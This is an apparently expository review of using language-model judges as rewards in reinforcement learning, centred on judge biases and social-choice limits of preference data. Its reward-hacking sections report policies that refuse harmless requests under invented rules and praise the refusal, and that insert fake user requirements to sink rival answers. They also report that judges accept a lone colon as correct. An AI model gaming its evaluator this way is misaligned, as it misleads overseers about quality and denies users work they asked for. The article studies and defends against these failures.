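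Over thousands of groups, though, the errors in this model cancel, and good poems still score higher on average. A constant shrinkage slows learning but doesn't change its direction. The random variation in a verdict is almost the same at 57.5% accuracy as at 64.7%, so the less accurate judge needs about $(0.29/0.15)^2$, or nearly four, times as many comparisons for an equally reliable average.

This assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every pair and that its errors are independent. The second assumption has a simple test.

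### Eight votes that aren't independent

A generative judge can assess the same pair several times and take a majority vote. If every vote were independently right with probability $p$, and a coin settled 4–4 splits, the accuracy of eight votes would be

$$\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}p^k(1-p)^{8-k} + \frac{1}{2}\binom{8}{4}p^4(1-p)^4$$

Jia and colleagues measured what eight votes actually achieved:

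| Test set | One vote | Eight votes, if independent | Eight votes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 57.5% | 66.0% | 59.2% |
| Everyday writing | 54.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |

Voting produced a fifth of the predicted gain on the first set and half on the second. The judge tends to repeat the same mistake on a given pair, and asking again can't correct that. In the extreme case, if a judge were always right about 57.5% of pairs and always wrong about the rest, no number of votes would improve its accuracy.

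Voting helped more on questions with right answers. On JudgeBench, nine votes raised the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' judge from 56.9% to 64.1%. This benchmark result uses a stricter rule, which counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. Using thirty votes added less than another point, so this judge also makes some errors that more votes don't correct.

Errors that recur are the worrying kind for training, because they don't cancel over many groups.

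### Position, length, style and cycles

Swapping the order of two answers shouldn't change which one wins. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), it changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on which of four judges was used. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertisements, eight judges changed an average of 31% of their verdicts. Chen and colleagues found a wider range on creative writing, from 10.6% of pairs for Kimi K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict half the time, so GPT-4o-mini was mostly choosing by position.

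The direction of position bias varies by model. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that on one set of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer in both orders 794 times and the first answer in both orders only once. DeepSeek V4 Flash was close to balanced on those summaries, yet it changed its verdict on 62% of Chen and colleagues' creative-writing pairs when the answers were swapped, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

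*Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds less position bias in larger models and in reasoning models. Across 21 judges, the share of verdicts for the first answer differed from one half by between 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19.2 (Qwen3 8B). This measures only the net preference for one position, so a judge could often change its verdict when the answers are swapped and still score zero.

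In LitBench's raw data, the longer story had more upvotes in 65% of pairs. LitBench removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A model trained without this step strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs, and its accuracy on the balanced test stopped improving at about 70%.

**The judge's own style.** According to *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model's scores for stories differed significantly from people's on all 11 dimensions of creativity tested. The model systematically favored machine-written text, even though it wasn't told who had written each story. On some dimensions it gave every machine-written story the same score, although the stories came from different models. A general preference for machine text is harmless within a GRPO group, because the policy wrote every answer. The identical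 scores are a bigger problem, because the judge has to tell machine-written stories apart.

**Cycles.** A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports this in 10.8% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) treated flipped verdicts as ties and found virtually no true cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in six judges. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were milder ones in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C didn't tie. A true cycle does little harm when the judge compares all pairs, because each of the three answers gets one win against the other two. In a knockout, the order in which they are paired would determine which one advances.

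### Does comparing answers make bias worse?

Pairwise judging is meant to help a judge see differences more clearly by showing both answers together. Tripathi and colleagues argue that this also makes irrelevant differences stand out. They had a model rewrite the losing answer in pairs from MT-Bench to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. Four open-weight judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons. When the same judges scored answers one at a time, the winner changed in only 9% of cases.

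Single scores are stable partly because they are coarse. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, so that a tie was the right verdict, single scores tied 85% to 93% of the time. The pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed it. But a judge that gives most answers the same score is hard to learn from, which is why researchers turned to comparisons.

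A further experiment by Tripathi and colleagues is more convincing because a program could check which response was correct. Each pair contained a response that followed every formatting instruction and another that broke at least one. Pairwise comparisons and single scores both usually favored the compliant response. Making the faulty response more assertive made comparisons much less accurate, especially when it broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed the accuracy of single scores.

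Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better method depends on the pairs. They used ordinary answers from MT-Bench and a set of deceptive pairs, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't do what the user asked. These are the judges' accuracies:

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, single scores | Ordinary pairs, compared | Deceptive pairs, single scores | Deceptive pairs, compared |
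|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

On ordinary pairs, judges were more accurate when they compared two answers directly than when they scored each one separately. They were less accurate on deceptive pairs, though only by 2 points for GPT-4o. Some of the advantage on ordinary pairs may come from cases where the separate scores tied but people preferred one answer. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts on deceptive pairs, the judge's explanation still correctly identified the worse answer's weakness.

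Jeong and colleagues therefore had the judge write a separate critique of each answer before comparing the two. On deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4o-mini lost about 3 points on ordinary pairs, and GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed on either kind. In a group, the critiques add only one call per answer, because the judge can reuse them across comparisons. Comparing every pair among eight poems would take 36 calls, eight for the critiques and 28 for the comparisons.

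Scoring answers one at a time doesn't remove position bias either. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges choosing a score from a five-point rubric favoured certain positions in the list. One judge picked the first-listed score too often, and another picked the last one too often.

The results suggest that comparison is the better choice for training while the policy writes ordinary answers, but a riskier one if the policy starts to write polished answers that miss the point. Reinforcement learning can push a policy towards such answers, as the next section describes.

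### Swaps, ties and consistency training

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does this after finding that three small judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs. If the verdict changes with the order, the program can count the pair as a tie.

Chen and colleagues' figures show what this is worth. A judge that picks the same position in both orders is right exactly once, so its flipped pairs contribute an accuracy of 50%. The rest of its accuracy must come from the pairs on which its verdict was stable (ignoring any ties it declared):

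| Judge | Verdicts that flip | Accuracy on all pairs | Implied accuracy on stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 63.9% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |

Kimi almost never flips its verdict, but its accuracy is barely above chance. DeepSeek flips on most pairs, but it is right about nearly three-quarters of the others. A researcher who chose between them by flip rate would pick the wrong judge. If flips were counted as ties, DeepSeek would give a verdict on only 38% of pairs, but those verdicts would be much more reliable.

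The alternative is to let the judge declare ties itself. Tripathi and colleagues found that judges seldom do so when comparing answers, and a tie option can also make a judge look better than it is. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reasonably counts "equal" in both orders as consistent, but a judge that always answered "equal" would then get a perfect score. The paper therefore also reports how often the judge picks the same winner in both orders.

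Training can also reduce flips. Jia and colleagues do this with a position-bias weight, and Xu and colleagues do it by putting both orders of a pair in one GRPO group. Xu and colleagues' method raised the judge's score on JudgeBench from 49.1% to 56.9%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary GRPO on balanced data. But that score requires the right verdict in both orders, so it can rise because a judge has become more consistent, even if its judgement is no better. Before training, the judge was consistent on 68.9% of pairs and right on about 71% of those. Afterwards it was consistent on 81.1% and right on about 70% of those. Its accuracy on a single verdict, again counting flipped pairs as half right, rose only from about 65% to 66%.

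Removing a judge's position bias doesn't necessarily make it agree more with people. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, balancing the order of the scores clearly improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for judges that had been strongly biased.

### How a less accurate judge could train a better writer

Jia and colleagues' pairwise judge may have trained a better policy than their scalar model did, even though the scalar model was more accurate. Human readers didn't clearly confirm the difference.

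A judge can be accurate for a bad reason. On LitBench's raw pairs, a program that always chose the longer story would be right 65% of the time, well above the pairwise judge's 57.5% on its own test. Used as a reward, that program would only train a policy to write more. A judge with random errors would train it slowly but in the right direction. Jia and colleagues' scalar model may have had some of this bias toward length, given how much padding its policy added.

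The test may also have favoured the scalar model, which trained on 20 times as many of the team's preference pairs. If its extra accuracy came partly from learning those annotators' habits, that accuracy might not carry over to a new policy's writing. LitBench's model lost most of its advantage this way when it judged machine-written stories instead of Reddit ones.

It also matters which pairs a judge gets wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two poems of nearly equal quality have about the same chance of winning, so a wrong verdict on them barely affects the overall ranking. A wrong verdict on a very good poem and a very bad one distorts the ranking much more. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The judges that erred on pairs close in quality recovered the true ranking much better than those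 that erred on pairs far apart.

The same held for six real judges, which ranked school texts by how easy they are to read and student essays by quality. A judge's consistency on distant pairs strongly predicted how well its ranking matched the human one (a correlation of 0.90), but its consistency on close pairs hardly predicted this (0.25). On the school texts, the small model Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well.

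How much this helps in training depends on how much the policy's answers differ in quality. The 200 school texts ranged widely in difficulty, so many pairs were far apart. Eight poems by one policy on one prompt may all be close in quality, especially late in training, in which case most of the comparisons are of the kind the judge gets wrong most often. A benchmark for training judges would need to draw each pair from a single policy's answers to the same prompt and report accuracy separately for close and distant pairs.

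## What happens when a model is trained hard against its judge?

Even a well-chosen set of test pairs contains only answers that somebody has already written. A policy in training keeps producing new ones, and the rewards steer it towards whatever the judge overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

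$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. GRPO reinforces a point of bias exactly as much as a point of quality, and bias, unlike noise, doesn't average out. *Reward hacking* occurs when the average of $B$ keeps rising while average quality stalls or falls.

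Nobody can measure $r_{\text{true}}$ for a poem, which makes hacking hard to study. One workaround is to use a stronger model's verdicts as a proxy for true quality.

### A stand-in for true quality

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did this at Meta and Yale. Their "gold standard" is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The experiment has three steps:

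1. The gold standard scores about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learn to predict those scores. Some output a score immediately, and others reason in writing first.
3. Each of these judges supplies the rewards for training a policy, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold standard then rates the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The same gold-standard model sets the judge's training targets and grades the finished policy. So if a policy's reward from the judge rises while its gold-standard score falls, the policy must be exploiting the judge's errors in predicting the gold standard, not a difference between the training and grading standards.

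### Judges that don't reason

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually scored 9 out of 9 with their own judge, but their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. This happened with every size of judge and all three starting policies, although with larger judges the fall generally came later and from a higher peak.

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to its starting model. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy hacked the judge every time. The penalty applies to any movement away from the starting model, whether towards better writing or towards a trick, so it can also limit improvement. When Motwani and colleagues added a KL penalty to their method for training story writers, the policy's win rate against the untrained model fell from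 73.9% to 50.5%, which erased almost the whole gain.

Rubrics didn't prevent hacking either. The gold standard wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these lists during its own training and the policy's. The judge's agreement with the gold standard rose, but the policy still learned to exploit the judge.

### Judges that reason

The judges that reasoned in writing first imitated the gold standard's own reasoning, a form of *distillation*. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

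$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ is the gold standard's. An invalid score earned −1.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of these judges, the policies' gold-standard scores kept rising. Agreement between judge and gold standard does not explain the difference. In this table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Did the policy's gold-standard score hold up? |
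|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled then GRPO | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled then GRPO | 89.3 | Yes |

The judge that agreed most often with the gold standard failed as a training signal. The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold standard almost equally often, but only training against the distilled one produced a policy that scored highly under the gold standard.

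The amount of reasoning also mattered. Judges that imitated short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to worse hacking than judges that imitated reasoning of about 200 tokens. The successful 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 982 tokens.

With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B policy. In all of them, the policy refused a harmless request, cited a nonexistent rule against it, and praised its own refusal. For example, it refused to write an essay on the habits of successful people.

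In the example Liu and colleagues publish, gpt-oss-120b accepts the invented rule and gives the answer a 9. Its instructions already told it to give very low scores to answers written to win a high score. The trick still worked after the researchers rewrote those instructions several times to prevent it.

Distillation may have made the problem harder to detect. A judge trained on the gold standard's reasoning can also pick up its weaknesses, so a trick that earns high scores from one is likely to work on the other. The judges trained without that reasoning probably had different weaknesses, so the gold standard could detect when policies exploited them. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would explain why the agreement figures were similar but the outcomes were opposite.

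### Nearly level with o3

Liu and colleagues also trained a *pairwise* judge with 8 billion parameters. It reasoned before choosing and matched the gold standard's choice on 94.8% of test pairs. Each of the policy's answers was rewarded according to its win rate against the other answers in its group. A version of the judge that didn't reason matched the gold standard on 90.0% of pairs, and the policy trained with it hacked it in the same way as before.

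They tested the policy trained on the reasoning judge on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 compares each response with a baseline system's, and the scores include a correction for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the 4B single-score judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
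| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

On these figures, an 8-billion-parameter model writes about as well as o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2025. Without the style correction, the smaller model scores 99.2% on creative writing, ten points above o3.

Besides praising its own work, the pairwise policy had learned to deceive by writing extra requirements into its answers and presenting them as part of the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine and marked the other response down for missing them. Pairwise comparison can reward this tactic because an answer can win by making its rival look worse, as well as by looking better itself.

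The trick worked less well for the Qwen policies trained on single-score judges, which scored lower on Arena-Hard.

### What the two high scores missed

The 94.8% accuracy figure is for pairs of ordinary answers. If one test pair in a thousand contains a fake refusal, a judge that gets every such pair wrong can still score 99.9%. But if training then teaches the policy to write fake refusals for every prompt, the judge will be wrong about nearly everything it reads. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well the judge will do during training, because training changes the answers it sees.

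The benchmark was supposed to be an independent check. It used a different judge, different prompts and a different format from those of the single-score training, and the trick worked anyway. (GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that another developer's model would not have. Both date from 2025, and newer judges may resist this particular trick.)

A planted bias gives a cleaner view of the same failure. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer praised itself. The control had no bonus:

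| Model | Strict instruction-following test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without the bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with the self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model that learned to praise itself became much worse at following instructions, but it ranks first on Arena-Hard. When the training data consisted of medical questions, however, self-praise lowered both the medical score and the Arena-Hard score.

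The timing of hacking also varied. On the instruction data, a policy began to exploit a bonus for certain words around step 116, but didn't begin to exploit the self-praise bonus until about step 478. The favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, so ordinary training made them more common, whereas self-praise appeared more often in bad answers. A short trial run can therefore show no hacking only because the policy hasn't found the weakness yet.

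These findings matter for the claim that models trained on comparisons write better, because most of the evidence for it comes from language-model judges, sometimes on a benchmark where near-gibberish had scored well. A judge's approval is stronger evidence if a person has also read the outputs.

### A colon for an answer

Judges can fail even when they are given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was checking the policy's responses to questions against reference answers. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the policy had stopped answering the questions and was writing only openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

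The researchers then gave ten such strings to a range of judges, including a blank space and a single colon. On one set of questions from many subjects, the judges wrongly accepted them this often:

| Judge | Average over ten strings | Worst string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
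| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

For the question about the Thirty Years' War, a judge can report that a response consisting only of a colon matches the reference answer, "the Peace of Westphalia".

Being larger didn't protect a judge, as the results for the two Qwen models show. Asking judges to reason step by step or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the results worse. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably.

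Retraining helped most. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained two new judges. On the questions in the table, these judges accepted the ten strings at most 0.2% of the time, though none of the strings had appeared among the fragments. On another set, the larger of the new judges still accepted some strings about 5% of the time. The smaller one agreed with people as well as before. This is good evidence that retraining can fix a known weakness, but the training fragments and the test strings are the same sort of trick, and an invented rule is not.

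A pairwise judge offers some protection against blank answers, because a blank answer has to beat a real one. That protection would disappear if every answer in the group were blank.

### Stronger judges

A better judge is the most obvious defence, and it helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b, the model Liu and colleagues used as their gold standard). Both judges marked answers against a rubric. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

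With the weak judge, the share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it didn't grow, staying between 15% and 28%. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but about a seventh as often.

Even with an accurate judge, training on a bad rubric can make answers worse. The panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so adding material was the easiest way to raise the score.

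The panel consists of models too, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that it may share failures with the judges it checks.

### Criteria that change during training

When Motwani and colleagues trained a model against a fixed rubric with a single criterion, such as plot coherence, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked near step 100 and then fell. The researchers therefore use a growing rubric, which gains a criterion every 100 steps.

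Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use a simpler method, which drops a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. All the answers in a group face the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policy every 20 steps. These are the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy on science questions:

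| Criteria dropped | Peak score | Fall by step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 21.5 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 18.0 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 16.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. All three policies peaked near step 200, so saving the model at that point would have helped far more than dropout did. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, about 14 points above where the dropout runs finished.

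It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training judge's score keeps rising. A stronger judge can show when quality peaks, as long as the policy isn't fooling it too. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The signal can't detect a flawed rubric, because the gap also narrows when the policy absorbs a bad one.

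Researchers can also revise the criteria in response to what the policy does. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such revisions address only behaviour the policy has already produced. It proposes that researchers simulate the hacking and repair the rubric before training begins.

### Critics that train alongside the policy

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) updates the critic as the policy improves. The critic writes several critiques of the same draft, and the policy revises the draft once for each critique. A judge reads the whole exchange and scores it from 1 to 10 on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. The critic trains on these scores with GRPO. The policy then trains with DPO to prefer its better revisions to its first drafts,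 and the cycle repeats.

Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 76.72 with this method. The gain was larger than with a fixed critic, which suggests that a fixed critic's feedback becomes less useful as the policy changes.

However, the method is largely untested as a defence against hacking. The critic changes, but it is scored by another judge model, which it can learn to exploit. Language models also graded the benchmarks. Kim and colleagues show that a critic can keep up with a policy, but they don't rule out the two drifting together towards writing that only a judge would rate highly.

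### Principles before answers

Jia and colleagues' judge reads both answers before it writes the principles for judging them. According to *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, a judge that works in this order tends to fit its principles to the answers it has just read, a fault the paper calls *principle drift*. For example, after reading a long, ornate poem about the lighthouse, a judge might write the principle that good poems are rich in detail.

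In the proposed remedy, IP-GRM, the judge writes its principles from the prompt alone, then reads each answer and scores it against them. It uses the same principles for all eight poems in a group, so it needs to write them only once.

The developers report steadier training, better creative writing and a judge that is much harder to fool. The idea is sensible, takes little compute and removes one way for an answer to influence its own marking. But an answer can still mislead the judge about whether it meets a principle. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold-standard judge wrote the rubrics from the prompt alone, and the policy still hacked the judge that used them. That judge gave its score without reasoning, so we can't tell from this result how well IP-GRM would resist hacking. A closer test would be to train a policy against IP-GRM for over 1,000 steps and then have people read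 the results.

### Reading the outputs

Liu and colleagues suggest several further defences, including training judges on adversarial answers and combining different judges. In their own experiment, they found the fake refusals simply by reading the answers.

Reading works well against a common trick. If a share $p$ of a policy's outputs contains it, the chance that a random sample of $n$ outputs includes at least one example is

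$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Someone who reads 100 outputs has a 99.4% chance of seeing a trick that the policy uses in 5% of its outputs, and a 63% chance if the policy uses it in 1%. Once the policy uses the trick every time, reading one output is enough. The best time to check is after reward jumps suddenly, as it did after step 700 in Liu and colleagues' runs, or when the length of the answers changes sharply.

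A quick read is less likely to catch subtle hacking. An invented rule is obvious to anyone who knows that no such rule exists, but a slightly padded story or overconfident advice can look fine by itself. To catch those, readers need to compare the policy's outputs with an earlier version's, without knowing which is which, and someone needs to check the facts. Both checks are too slow to do at every training step, but they can be done every few hundred steps, which is frequent enough to choose which version of the model to keep.

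## What does a comparison or a keyed answer leave out?

Even if a judge always agreed with most readers and no policy could exploit it, its verdict would record only which of two poems won. The verdict would leave out how much better the winner was, who disagreed, and whether either poem was any good. A multiple-choice question leaves out the same information, and it also gives the policy no credit for an answer that isn't among the options.

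### A narrow win and a strong dislike

Suppose 100 readers rate two lighthouse poems out of 10:

| | Poem A | Poem B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 readers | 6 | 5 |
| 40 readers | 1 | 9 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 6.6 |

If readers choose poem A over poem B by 60 to 40, a judge trained on their choices learns to pick A, however highly they rated each poem. A scalar reward model also leaves out the ratings, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns any 60–40 split into a lead of 0.41 points.

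*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A company asks students which answers they prefer from a college admissions assistant. Most come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which saves most users a little time but may leave a few without the information they need to afford college.

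Collecting more votes would not help. If the 40 readers had given poem B a 2 instead of a 9, every vote would stay the same, but B's mean would be 3.8 and A would be the better choice on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the order of the mean ratings. They also prove that comparisons give the right order if readers' deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Deviations caused by ordinary carelessness may meet these conditions, but those for a poem that 40% of readers hate do not.

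Researchers sometimes have the ratings and discard them. *Beyond Correctness* reports that, on WritingPreferenceBench's scale of 0 to 3, chosen texts had a median score of 3 in both English and Chinese, while rejected texts had a median of 2 in English and 1 in Chinese. The benchmark's accuracy measure treats the one-point and two-point gaps alike.

### What a larger group recovers

Comparing more than two poems recovers some of the lost information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on the choices of readers with different preferences ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random reader prefers it to another answer, which is essentially a win rate with a different reader judging each comparison.

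Put poems A and B in a group of eight. Suppose the 60 readers rank A first and B second, while the 40 rank B first and A last:

| | A's wins out of 7 | B's wins out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 readers | 7 | 6 |
| 40 readers | 0 | 7 |
| Average | 4.2 | 6.4 |

B now leads comfortably, although A would still beat it in a direct vote. The 40 readers place all six other poems between B and A, which gives a rough measure of how far apart they consider the two.

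This works only if the judge's verdicts vary as readers' do. If the judge always gave the majority's verdict, A would beat all seven rivals and B would beat six, so A would win again. Making a judge more decisive can therefore discard information about the strength of preferences.

Borda count also gives readers a reason to lie. If the 60 readers ranked B last instead of second, B's average would fall to 2.8 wins, below A's.

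### How much satisfaction can a vote lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst case. They divide the best average satisfaction that any policy could achieve by the average that a training method achieves, and call the largest possible value of this ratio the method's *distortion*. Each reader's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. Readers choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a number $k$ that sets how decisive they are. If each reader supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

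$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

| $k$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Little information about how strongly readers prefer an answer is lost when they choose erratically, because they pick their favourite more often when they care more, so the vote totals carry some of that information. The loss is large when readers choose decisively, since they vote the same way whether they care a lot or a little.

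RLHF and DPO can do about twice as badly as this limit when $k$ is large, and far worse when training must also keep the policy close to a reference model. But we can't infer much about a typical set of readers from a worst case. The ranking of methods is also in dispute. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a reply whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### Three readers with three favourites

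Each of these readers has a clear order of preference:

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three judges prefer poem A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each poem therefore has a win rate of one half, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. The advantages would also be zero if nobody could tell the three poems apart.

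No set of scores can represent this cycle, since A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid scores. They train a model to read two answers and predict the probability $P$ that a random person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

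Such a policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, so no other policy can beat it more than half the time. In the example, a policy that always writes A loses two-thirds of its comparisons to one that always writes C. The equilibrium is to write each poem a third of the time.

The mixture is also more stable than a single winner. Munos and colleagues describe three types of reader whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a policy trained to maximise a reward model's score writes only one of three answers. The equilibrium policy writes the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A slight shift in the population can switch the reward-maximising policy to a different answer, but changes the equilibrium policy only slightly.

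Nash learning finds the equilibrium by comparing the policy's answers with answers from a blend of the current policy and the original one. The win rates described earlier compare answers with others from the current policy, which can make the policy cycle between answers: A wins when it mostly writes B, C wins when it mostly writes A, and B wins when it mostly writes C. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash learning to image models, also because Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent cycles.

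Nash learning does not account for how strongly readers feel, however. In the 60–40 example, most readers prefer A to B, so the equilibrium is to write only A, however strongly the others prefer B. And when tastes form a cycle, each reader gets their favourite only a third of the time.

### Judges for particular readers

If the policy were given each reader's preference, it could write A for the 60 who prefer it and B for the other 40. The mean rating would be 7.2, higher than for either poem alone. Comparisons would be enough for this, because each reader's choices show which poem they prefer. How strongly readers prefer one answer matters mainly when everyone has to get the same one.

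Researchers could describe one reader's taste to a judge that accepts written principles, like NVIDIA's. Learning tastes from data is harder. Gölz and colleagues point out that researchers can't sort readers into groups if each reader supplies only one anonymous comparison.

Most preference datasets also have only a few people's opinions about each pair. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 opinions on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, and found that people often split almost evenly. They also collected 25 ratings for each of 750 single answers. Reward models and judges matched the average rating less well when people disagreed about an answer, or when the answers were close in quality. Part of this drop is statistical, because an average of 25 conflicting ratings is noisy, and any judge's correlation with people tends to fall when the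 answers differ less.

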